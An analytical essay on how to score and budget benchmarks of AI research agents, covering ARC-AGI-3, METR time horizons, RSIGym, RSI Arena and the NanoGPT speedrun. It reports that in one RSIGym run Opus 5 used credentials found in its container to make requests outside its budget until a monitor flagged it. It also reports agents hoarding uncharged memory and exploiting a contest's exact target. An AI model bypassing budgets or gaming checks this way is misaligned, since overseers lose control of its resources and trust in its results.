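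Another odd effect of the scale is that a complete failure scores only 0.1 less than making no change. An agent that ruins the model half the time and closes 12% of the gap the other half would average 0.104, slightly more than an agent that changes nothing. Chi and colleagues hope others will use the score to train agents, which might then learn to take such risks.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) measures how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. Each is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player is never told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible.

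The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. About ten members of the public tried each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline at launch in March 2026 was the second-best of the ten. At that point, no level could score more than 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that both rules changed on 14 April. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level (the slower of the middle two if the number is even), and a level can score up to 1.15.

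ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level except one still couldn't reach 100%.

*VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for such games, writes out the rule in the official scoring program:

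level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 1, a system that takes 20 scores 0.25, and a system that takes 100 scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01. On the official leaderboard, the third system would score 0. To save money, the organisers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, so they would stop this one at 50, before it finished the level.

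Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 and the fifth contributes 5/15. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished.

Squaring the ratio can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline, and another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The system that finished scores 25% and the one that got stuck scores 40%. Without the square, the system that finished would score 50% and rank first. The designers square the ratio because they think 50% is too generous for a player who needs twice as many actions. That is defensible, but someone who wanted the game finished would prefer the system with the lower score.

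Only actions count against a system's score. A system can reason for hours before each move, or write a program that simulates the game and test a thousand plans in it, without lowering its score. The designers chose to count actions because this allows a direct comparison between people and machines. The leaderboard shows the cost of each run on a separate axis. People's thinking doesn't count against them either, but the organisers asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off at 30.

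ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. A typical person does not score 100%. In the results table for the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, so a score of 100% means matching the typical successful player.

Forum writer momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the scale was set up to give people high scores and machines low ones, and that it is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches people. The second objection goes too far, because a system that takes 20% more actions than the baseline still scores 0.69 on a level. But momom2 is right that the scale can hardly register better-than-human play. A system reaches the maximum score of 1.15 when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and further savings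 don't raise its score. *VISTA* therefore also reports total actions, to distinguish between runs with the same score.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone.

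METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so it can be written as:

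log-odds of success = slope × (log of horizon − log of task length)

When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the log-odds of success are 0, which means a 50% chance. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would succeed on 33% of eight-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour.

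METR's method uses the same model of ability and difficulty as the log-odds scale, but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. The result is in hours, which are easier to interpret than log-odds. There is also no maximum score, so METR can keep adding longer tasks as models improve.

Scoring tasks by how long they take people only works if longer tasks are also harder for AI. This is true on average for METR's own tasks, but with a lot of variation. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

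The differences between fields are much larger. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The note also cites OpenAI's finding that a model's success rate on a set of freelance programming jobs did not correlate with the jobs' prices, which should roughly track the hours of work. A time horizon therefore describes a model's ability on one family of tasks, and a specialised system could have a long horizon in its own field and a very short one elsewhere.

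METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs the model to fail enough tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, but METR (2026) counts only 31 that take people eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of those, the data no longer show where its success rate starts to fall, and the estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

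The uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Noise in the human times adds further error. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. Differences of 10% or 20% between two leading models therefore mean very little.

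METR has since added harder tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can extend the scale, but they don't account for some kinds of work being hard for AI for reasons other than length.

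Critics doubt that the horizons apply to real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that company data show much shorter horizons on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports Naam, estimating that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve through these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours.

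Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and OpenAI's hours are not quite comparable with METR's, because METR times people who are new to the task. METR says that someone who knew the project would probably be faster, so a job that counts as four hours in its suite might count as two inside a company. This could explain part of the difference between OpenAI's two hours and METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, but probably not all of it.

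## The case for giving every system the same budget

The simplest way to compare self-improvers is to give them all the same system to improve, the same tools and the same budget. If one agent produces a better system than another, its advantage can't come from an easier starting point, faster hardware or more money. On this view, the advantage comes from the quality of the agent's research decisions, such as which failures it investigated, what it tried and when it stopped. Two experiments from 2026 apply this idea with unusual care.

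### RSIGym

In RSIGym, the research agent works in a small container without a GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models. It has to call remote services for everything expensive. These services train models, run them, evaluate them, sell the output of leading models for use as training examples, and provide computers for other work. An authorisation service checks the agent's balance before each call and records the cost afterwards. The agent can look up its balance at any time, and any training in progress stops if the money runs out.

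An agent with its own rented GPU uses its allowance even while it is thinking and the GPU is idle. In RSIGym, an agent uses its allowance only while a service is working. It also doesn't have to install drivers or configure a training cluster, which is why Meng and colleagues think differences between agents reflect their research decisions.

In the main experiment, six research agents each made a separate run for each of five benchmarks, with a budget of $500 per run. Every run started from the same base model and minimal harness. At the end of each run, the agent submitted one model and one harness, which the platform evaluated once under fixed settings, with three attempts at each task. The overall score is the average gap closed, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 0.4809.

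| Research agent | Average gap closed | Spent, of $2,500 | Hours taken | Came first on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.481 | $1,910.39 | 44.9 | AIME, Terminal-Bench |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | $2,083.50 | 32.0 | GPQA Diamond |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.434 | $1,095.60 | 39.2 | SWE-bench Verified |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.409 | $1,342.53 | 19.3 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.332 | $861.75 | 17.6 | None |
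| GPT-6 Sol | 0.208 | $161.73 | 16.0 | SkillsBench |

The agent in last place had the highest score on SkillsBench, a set of science, office and finance tasks. Its lead over Opus 5 was about one attempt in 111, so it may well have been luck.

The run records support the same-budget view. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek dealt with an early model's malformed tool requests, trained a later model on 227 worked examples, and closed 43% of the gap. GPT-6 Sol submitted its system without completing any tests of it and closed 2%. Both had the same starting system, services and money, so it is reasonable to attribute much of the difference to how they did the research.

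Luck is harder to rule out, because each agent attempted each benchmark only once. When Rank and colleagues repeated some of their PostTrainBench runs three times with everything held fixed, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs. Averages over many tasks vary less, but a lead as small as Opus 5's over Opus 5.5 might disappear if the runs were repeated.

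Meng and colleagues also tested a larger budget by giving Opus 5 and Astra $1,000 each to repeat two of the benchmarks. Three of the four results improved, though Astra's two gains were small (7 more successes in 300 attempts and 5 more in 267). On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower. An agent with $1,000 can do everything that an agent with $500 can, so the drop must have come from bad luck or worse choices, not the extra money itself. None of the four runs used up its $1,000, and four single runs are too few to establish how much a larger budget helps.

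### RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models the larger task of turning a base model into an assistant that people like using. They all started from the same Nvidia base model of about 30 billion parameters. In the first stage, they had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (for example, ten GPUs for 100 hours) and $300 of API credit for their own model calls. They shared a cluster of 64 GPUs and often had to queue. Each agent could nominate a saved model as often as it liked, and the last nomination the platform accepted was final.

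Huang and colleagues then tested the models on 20 benchmarks that the agents had not known in advance, 16 for capability and four for safety. They also let people put questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In the resulting ratings, a model 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, so the main rating adjusts for length and formatting.

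In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had another three days, about 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve it. These are the resources each agent used and the adjusted ratings of its models:

| Research agent | Stage 1 GPU-hours | Stage 1 API cost | Stage 1 rating | Stage 2 GPU-hours | Stage 2 API cost | Stage 2 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | 1,095 | 132 | $117 | 1,061 |
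| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | 1,038 | 120 | $144 | 1,008 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | $53 | 1,025 | 227 | $64 | 971 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | $45 | 1,024 | 144 | $23 | 993 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | 1,002 | 522 | $13 | 1,030 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | $51 | 982 | 293 | $26 | 929 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | 981 | 10 | $4 | 986 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | 938 | 482 | $44 | 958 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | $49 | 934 | 434 | $34 | 992 |
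| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | 887 | 516 | $73 | 1,019 |

Astra trained the best model in both stages. On the 12 benchmarks where Nvidia's own assistant clearly beats the base model, Astra's model closed a median of 76% of the gap in the first stage and 87% in the second. In both stages, human ratings adjusted for style put Astra's model level with Nvidia's assistant, which ran with its reasoning switched off. Without the adjustment, Nvidia's assistant was ahead.

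During the second stage, eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap to Nvidia's assistant in the human ratings, but the median gain on the benchmarks was only two points of the gap there. DeepSeek's model improved most in the human ratings, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

Spending did not predict the ratings. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.21 between GPU-hours and rating in the first stage, and 0.27 between total API cost and rating in the second. With only ten agents, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.65 in either direction, so these figures don't rule out a moderate relationship.

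The most striking case is Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose first-stage model cost about $70 to make, compared with about $3,400 for Muse Spark's. People rated Gemini's slightly higher, although the margins of error overlap. These costs assume a price of roughly $3.20 per GPU-hour, based on Huang and colleagues' estimate that their whole study would have cost about $47,000 at cloud prices.

### Spending limits and actual spending

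These tables also show that agents with the same limit can use very different amounts of it, which is a weakness of the same-budget view. In RSIGym, GPT-6 Sol used 6.5% of its allowance and Opus 5.5 used 83.3%. PostTrainBench allows ten hours, but GPT-5.3 Codex at medium reasoning effort took 53 minutes on average.

Across all six agents in RSIGym, those that spent more generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking, because Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek beat Astra while spending less. That is true of the top four, but those two neighbouring pairs are the only differences between the order by spending and the order by score. Hours taken track score even more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so Opus 5 may have beaten the GPT models partly because it worked for longer. The GPT agents ended all of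 their runs voluntarily, after 9 to 12 hours of research in total, whereas the two Claude agents took 24 and 37 hours.

Causation could also run the other way, since a more capable agent may find more experiments worth doing. Only the $1,000 trial gave the same agents a different budget, and its results were mixed.

Spending tracked the score in RSIGym but not in RSI Arena. The reason is unclear, but one plausible explanation is that much of the GPU time in RSI Arena produced nothing useful. Astra spent about half of its first-stage GPU time on models that it never nominated. Several other agents lost hours to memory errors, and GLM-5.3 ran 39 test jobs before it gave up on a standard training program and wrote its own. RSIGym's services remove most of this engineering work, so a dollar spent there is more likely to buy a working experiment.

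### Tokens outside the budget

RSIGym's $500 budget excludes the research agent's own tokens, and Meng and colleagues do not report how much these cost. RSI Arena limits them through the API credit, but an agent can't exchange unused GPU time for more credit.

A limit on GPU time alone can leave out much of the cost. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark of AI research tasks, puts the cost of a complete pass at over $300 in API charges and about $360 in GPU time, so such a limit would cover little more than half of the total.

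The proportion also varies widely between agents. In Vals AI's language-model training task, 24 hours on an H100 cost $60 to $72 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues quote. Running the models themselves cost from $24 to $852, and the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.5, came last. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in API charges for what appears to be a full set of 28 runs, and GPT-5.2 cost under $35. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, a difference of about one standard deviation. Opus 4.6 ranks higher under the ten-hour limit, but a buyer could reasonably prefer GPT-5.2 because it costs much less.

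Free tokens also give an agent a reason to move work outside the budget, for instance by writing training examples itself instead of buying them from another model. In one RSIGym run, Opus 5 broke the rules. It found the credentials for its own model in the container, confirmed that using them left its balance unchanged, and made 15 successful requests that bypassed the budget. A monitoring agent then alerted the researchers, who stopped the run and excluded it from the results. The requests were worth only six cents, but a less closely watched agent could have obtained much more this way.

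Something similar happened in RSI Arena with computer memory. A budget limits only the use of resources that are charged to it, and agents could reserve memory at no charge. On one machine, MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four jobs that reserved so much memory that four GPUs stood idle and GLM-5.3's job could not start. Over 24 hours, eight agents submitted 427 jobs with large memory requests, until the organisers imposed a cap.

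### Past training

Neither experiment equalises the computing power used to train the research agents. The six agents in RSIGym come from three companies, which used different and largely undisclosed amounts. Some of that training may have been on very similar research tasks.

The cost of past training arguably doesn't matter to someone choosing an agent to use today, because the companies have already spent that money and the buyer pays only for tokens. The price of tokens probably recovers some of the training cost, which is one more reason to count tokens in the budget. But past training costs could easily reverse the ranking for someone who wants to know the cheapest way to build a good self-improver, so a test with equal budgets can help that person much less.

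### Hours, GPU-hours, tokens or dollars

An organiser who sets a limit in one unit makes everything else free, so the choice of unit favours some systems over others.

A time limit favours agents that make progress quickly. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted a curve to their average scores over time. Claude Opus 4.8 reached half of its predicted ceiling after 0.8 hours. GLM 5.1 needed 4.8 hours, but its predicted ceiling was higher. A one-hour test would therefore understate GLM's eventual performance.

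Time limits also favour expensive ways of running a model. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at medium reasoning effort and 17.8% at high effort, where it used 2.8 times as many tokens. A limit on hours alone does not count those extra tokens. Unless the organiser also fixes the hardware, as PostTrainBench does, an entrant can make more progress per hour by renting more machines.

A budget set in GPU-hours favours agents that think at length and run few experiments. It also leaves out one of the main advantages of specialised systems, their lower spending on language-model calls. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a program that searches for good ways to train a model by reinforcement learning, following a fixed workflow that calls a language model only at set stages. A general agent doing the same job has to carry its whole conversation from one decision to the next, and the fixed workflow's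 API bill was 73 times smaller. A limit on tokens or dollars would count this saving in the specialised system's favour, although the effect would be small wherever GPU time makes up most of the cost.

Tokens are a sensible unit for the budget when experiments need very little processor time. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gives each model 100 million tokens to speed up a program that already trains a small image classifier in about two seconds. A token limit favours large models that achieve more per token, because it ignores the higher price their makers usually charge.

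Even tokens from a single model differ in price. MiniMax charges $0.015 per million for input that its servers have already stored and $0.60 per million for output, so 100 million tokens could cost from $1.50 to $60. The organiser must also decide which tokens to count. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a program that rewrites its own code, and estimates that 100 rounds use 33 million tokens for the rewriting and 50.6 million for testing the results. Counting only the rewriting would leave out 60% of the total.

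A single budget in dollars lets an agent trade one resource for another. In RSI Arena, Grok 4.7 ran out of API credit after 102 hours with 698 GPU-hours unused, worth about $2,200 at the price above. With a dollar budget, it could have spent that money on API credit and kept working. A dollar budget also favours cheap models and economical workflows, if it covers the agent's own tokens.

The drawback of dollars is that prices can change when the systems don't. A company could move its model up the ranking by cutting its prices, and results from different years would be hard to compare. This is mostly acceptable for buyers, who have to pay those prices. Dollars are probably the best unit for them, as long as the organisers also publish the GPU-hours and tokens used, so that others can recalculate the cost at current prices.

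### Is deciding how much to spend part of the skill?

Defenders of a common limit have a good reply to the complaint about unequal spending, because deciding how to use a budget is part of the research problem. A researcher with a grant has to decide how much to spend on each experiment and when to stop, and an agent that decides badly is a worse researcher. Meng and colleagues take this position.

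Gemini 3.8 Flash's behaviour in RSI Arena supports them. It stopped after 12 hours, when its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test Gemini had put together itself. On Huang and colleagues' benchmarks, the same model had closed only 41% of the gap to Nvidia's assistant. Gemini made a research mistake by relying on a test that was too easy, and forcing every agent to use the same budget would have hidden that mistake.

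However, these tests give no credit for saving money. GPT-6 Sol left $2,338 unspent in RSIGym, and it would have scored the same if it had spent everything to get the same result. RSI Arena's instructions offered a bonus that depended only on the quality of the model. Under such rules, an agent should keep going as long as another experiment might help, since it can always submit an earlier version. The tests reward persistence and good judgement about what to try next.

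Making an agent more persistent from outside is also fairly easy. Vals AI runs every agent in a loop until its time is up, so the agent can't end its run early. Kimi K3 sometimes treated its work as finished, then found improvements when the loop restarted it. If a simple loop can correct early stopping, a low score from an agent that stopped early is a poor guide to what a user could get from it. GPT-6 Sol might have done much better in RSIGym if something had made it continue, but finding out would require running it at several levels of spending.

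## The case for comparing cost curves

Testing a system at one budget gives only one point on the curve of its performance against total spending. If two agents improve at different rates, the one that leads at $500 may trail at $5,000, and a leaderboard at either budget would not show this. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare the whole curves.

### Agents and experts on RE-Bench

RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024, gave an early example of such a reversal. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but that the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

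Models have become much better at these tasks since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates from METR's run logs of 19% for OpenAI's o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same month as Opus 4.6 but succeeded only 25% of the time. These rates are based on whether each run passed a fixed threshold, so we can't tell from them whether experts would still overtake the newer models at 32 hours.

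In November 2025, the company Intology (2025) claimed that its research system Locus had outperformed human experts on RE-Bench when given the same resources. If the company's own claim is correct, the crossover had moved or disappeared within about a year.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed summarising such a crossover in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

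Finding the horizon requires two curves. For the agent's curve, METR runs the agent on a problem and records how much it has improved the result at each level of spending, including tokens and experiments. For the human curve, METR estimates the cost of the human labour needed for each further 1% of improvement from about the same starting point. It draws this curve as a straight line, which is a reasonable approximation for small gains.

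Suppose each 1% of improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Suppose also that an agent improves steadily by 1% over its first $1,000 of spending, then stops improving.

| Spent | Agent's gain | Humans' gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 0.4% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $5,000 | 1% | 2% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, although it stopped making progress at $1,000. An agent that gained the same 1% for $100 and then stalled would also have a horizon of $2,500. For agents that stall, the horizon therefore measures the size of the gain but not its cost.

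METR also describes a measure that does depend on the agent's price: the cost saving, which is the difference between what humans would have cost and what the agent cost, up to the point where it becomes cheaper to switch to humans. It is $1,500 for the first agent and $2,400 for the second. METR prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate, but the cost saving would be more useful to someone choosing between these two agents.

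### Why a second run does not double the gain

If an agent can gain 1% for $1,000, it is tempting to run it again on the improved program and expect another 1%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this usually fails. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of the apples, while the agent is like a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the low ones. As a share of the original apples:

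apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only humans can pick.

For example, suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within the agent's reach. The agent picks 90% of the remaining apples within its reach for every $1,000 spent on it, and humans pick 10% of all the remaining apples for every $1,000 spent on them. The agent picks 36 apples for its first $1,000 but only 3.6 for its second. Humans pick 10 apples for their first $1,000, but their total overtakes the agent's at about $4,850, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

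Cunningham and Shetty show that the best plan is to pay for the agent first and switch to humans once spending another dollar on either would get the same number of apples. In this example, a buyer should switch after spending about $1,140 on the agent, rather than $4,850.

The horizon also depends on who has already worked on the problem. After the agent has spent its first $1,000, only four of the 64 remaining apples are within its reach. A fresh copy of the agent starting at that point would have a horizon of about $300 instead of $4,850. Earlier human work has no such effect in the model, because humans pick high and low apples at the same rate, which leaves the share the agent can reach unchanged. So it would be unfair to compare one agent's horizon on an untouched problem with another's on a problem that agents have already worked on.

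The model also gives a reason to doubt that useful agents will automatically speed up AI progress permanently. Each new generation of agents can make somewhat harder improvements than the last, which allows a burst of progress until those improvements run out. The process sustains itself only if each burst makes the next generation capable enough to produce an even larger burst.

Real agents may not have such a sharp limit. In tests by METR, three newer models kept improving their results as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain. Doubling the spending fell far short of doubling the total gain, but the steady rise suggests that some improvements are harder for an agent to find without being out of reach.

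### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight H100 processors to train a 124-million-parameter model until its prediction error on unseen text falls to a fixed target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 successive records.

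METR (2026) examined 77 records in the spring and found four that credited an AI system alongside a human contributor. All four involved specialised systems built for this sort of research. Nobody disclosed what the work had cost, how many attempts had failed or how much the humans had steered it. The records therefore show that such systems can make real improvements, but they don't provide a cost curve.

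To draw the human line, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, with a combined speedup of 9.8%, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussion, which gave about 10 hours for each 1%. Opus had underestimated the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

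The two methods confirm each other less than they might seem to, because METR scaled one to match the other. They also agreed poorly on individual records. For example, one contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a change that Opus estimated at about seven.

METR's count omits some human effort. According to the interview notes, one contributor with 18 records spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, although the figure in METR's main text is only several days. If the 500 hours are right, they add about 28 hours to each of his records, and the true effort per record was probably about twice what METR counted.

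METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the 78th record, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 GPUs. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

The agents logged progress in every case, but some of it could have been luck, because training times vary from run to run. So METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and METR summarises the whole range as $0 to $3,000.

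Claude Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a gain of 4%, so humans were well ahead by the end of both runs. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300, or 22 hours of human work, for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and Shetty had earlier guessed that agents could do the equivalent of a week's work, or in another passage a month's.

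METR thinks its software was inefficient and ran too many experiments, but it also thinks fixing this would not change the horizons dramatically. The figures support this for Opus 4.8. Humans would charge $3,750 for a gain of 1.5%, so Opus 4.8's horizon couldn't have exceeded $3,750 unless the model had also found more improvements.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the main changes from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and judged that the project could merge roughly 70% of the ideas. But the mergeable ideas produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At METR's rate, humans would charge about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively, for the speedup from those ideas.

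One rejected change stopped training at the first check where the model's error reached the target. Another froze part of the model once its error was within about 0.001 of the target. Both saved time by exploiting the contest's exact target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading training data best, but he described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models.

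Small adjustments can still be valuable. In its earlier review, METR attributed about 21-fold of the contest's 31-fold speedup to shallow or moderately difficult changes, most of which people made. The agents' main problem was finding too few improvements that held up, not a lack of originality.

Another test on the same contest, Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, found that coding agents recovered 9.3% of the human progress in the period it covered. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, that period was five months and the agents had a fixed budget of H100 time. With a result at only one budget, we can't tell whether the agents had stalled or would have kept improving with ten times as much.

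### Leaders that change over time

Reversals also occur between AI models. In September 2026, Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* tested models on 29 machine-learning research tasks for 24 hours each. The agents could submit as often as they liked and saw a validation score after each submission, but never their score on the hidden test.

Bespoke Labs ranks models by their time-weighted average hidden-test score over the whole period. Suppose agent A reaches 0.4 immediately and stays there, while agent B holds 0.2 for six hours and then 0.5. B has the better solution after six hours, but its average doesn't overtake A's until after 18 hours. At 24 hours, B's average is 0.425, compared with 0.400 for A.

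Something similar happened with the leading models. GPT-6 Astra had the higher hidden-test score for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead after that. Fable's average score over the run did not pass Astra's until about hour 22, and then only narrowly, so a 20-hour exam with the same curves would have ranked Astra first. This is the benchmark maker's own result, and the final margin is small enough that a repeat might not reproduce it.

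An agent's score partway through a long run may also differ from its score in a shorter test. AutoResearchExam tells agents how much time they have left, so an agent with 24 hours may explore at first and score poorly after three hours. With a three-hour limit, it might have gone straight for quick gains. Finding out which agent would win a three-hour test would therefore require running that test separately.

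Prime Intellect, a company, found another reversal on a different track of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. Its paper *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
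| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 after a day but well behind it after about three and a half days. The final results aren't a fair ranking of all four models, since Fable ran for much longer than the others. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising, so the results also depend partly on luck.

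However, Fable and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal output tokens. Comparing models at a single budget can be enough to identify the leaders when they are far ahead. Curves matter most when models are close together or improve at very different rates.

### Problems with the measure

The expenditure horizon is very sensitive to the estimated cost of human work. METR recalculated it for three different human costs:

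| Human cost of each 1% | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the human cost makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times longer. It also changes the ranking, because GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead when human work is cheap. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 METR allowed for the run, so it relies on an estimate of what Opus would have done with more money. METR argues that the measure is still useful for comparing models, which seems right for large differences, but the dollar figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

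Earlier exposure to the problem can also distort the agent's curve. METR first started its agents from a November 2024 record, but Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had found later. METR set those runs aside and moved the start to March 2026, after which no model showed any knowledge of later records. The later start has a drawback, because AI systems had already contributed to the code by then and had presumably made some of the easy improvements.

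An experiment by Bespoke Labs suggests that a little prior knowledge can improve a model's results substantially. The company condensed the lessons of earlier research runs into one sentence and gave it to Claude Opus 5 as a hint. Over 22 tasks, the hint raised Opus's average score in a short run from 0.441 to 0.547, while a full-length run without the hint reached 0.592. The gain from the hint was therefore about 70% as large as the gain from the longer run. A developer that had trained its model on similar problems could give it a much larger advantage, and the cost of that training would not appear on the curve.

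The human line is also hard to draw when progress is uneven. In the speedrun's early days, people were mostly importing known techniques, and each 1% improvement cost only about $200 in labour. Since January 2025, the cost has been fairly steady, and no single record has cut the time by more than 8%. On a problem where people work for months before making a breakthrough, the line's slope would depend heavily on which months it covered.

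Changing prices are a problem here, as they are for dollar budgets, and wages matter too. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. A company that pays twice as much would spend $5,000 on human labour for each 1%, and its agents would have longer horizons.

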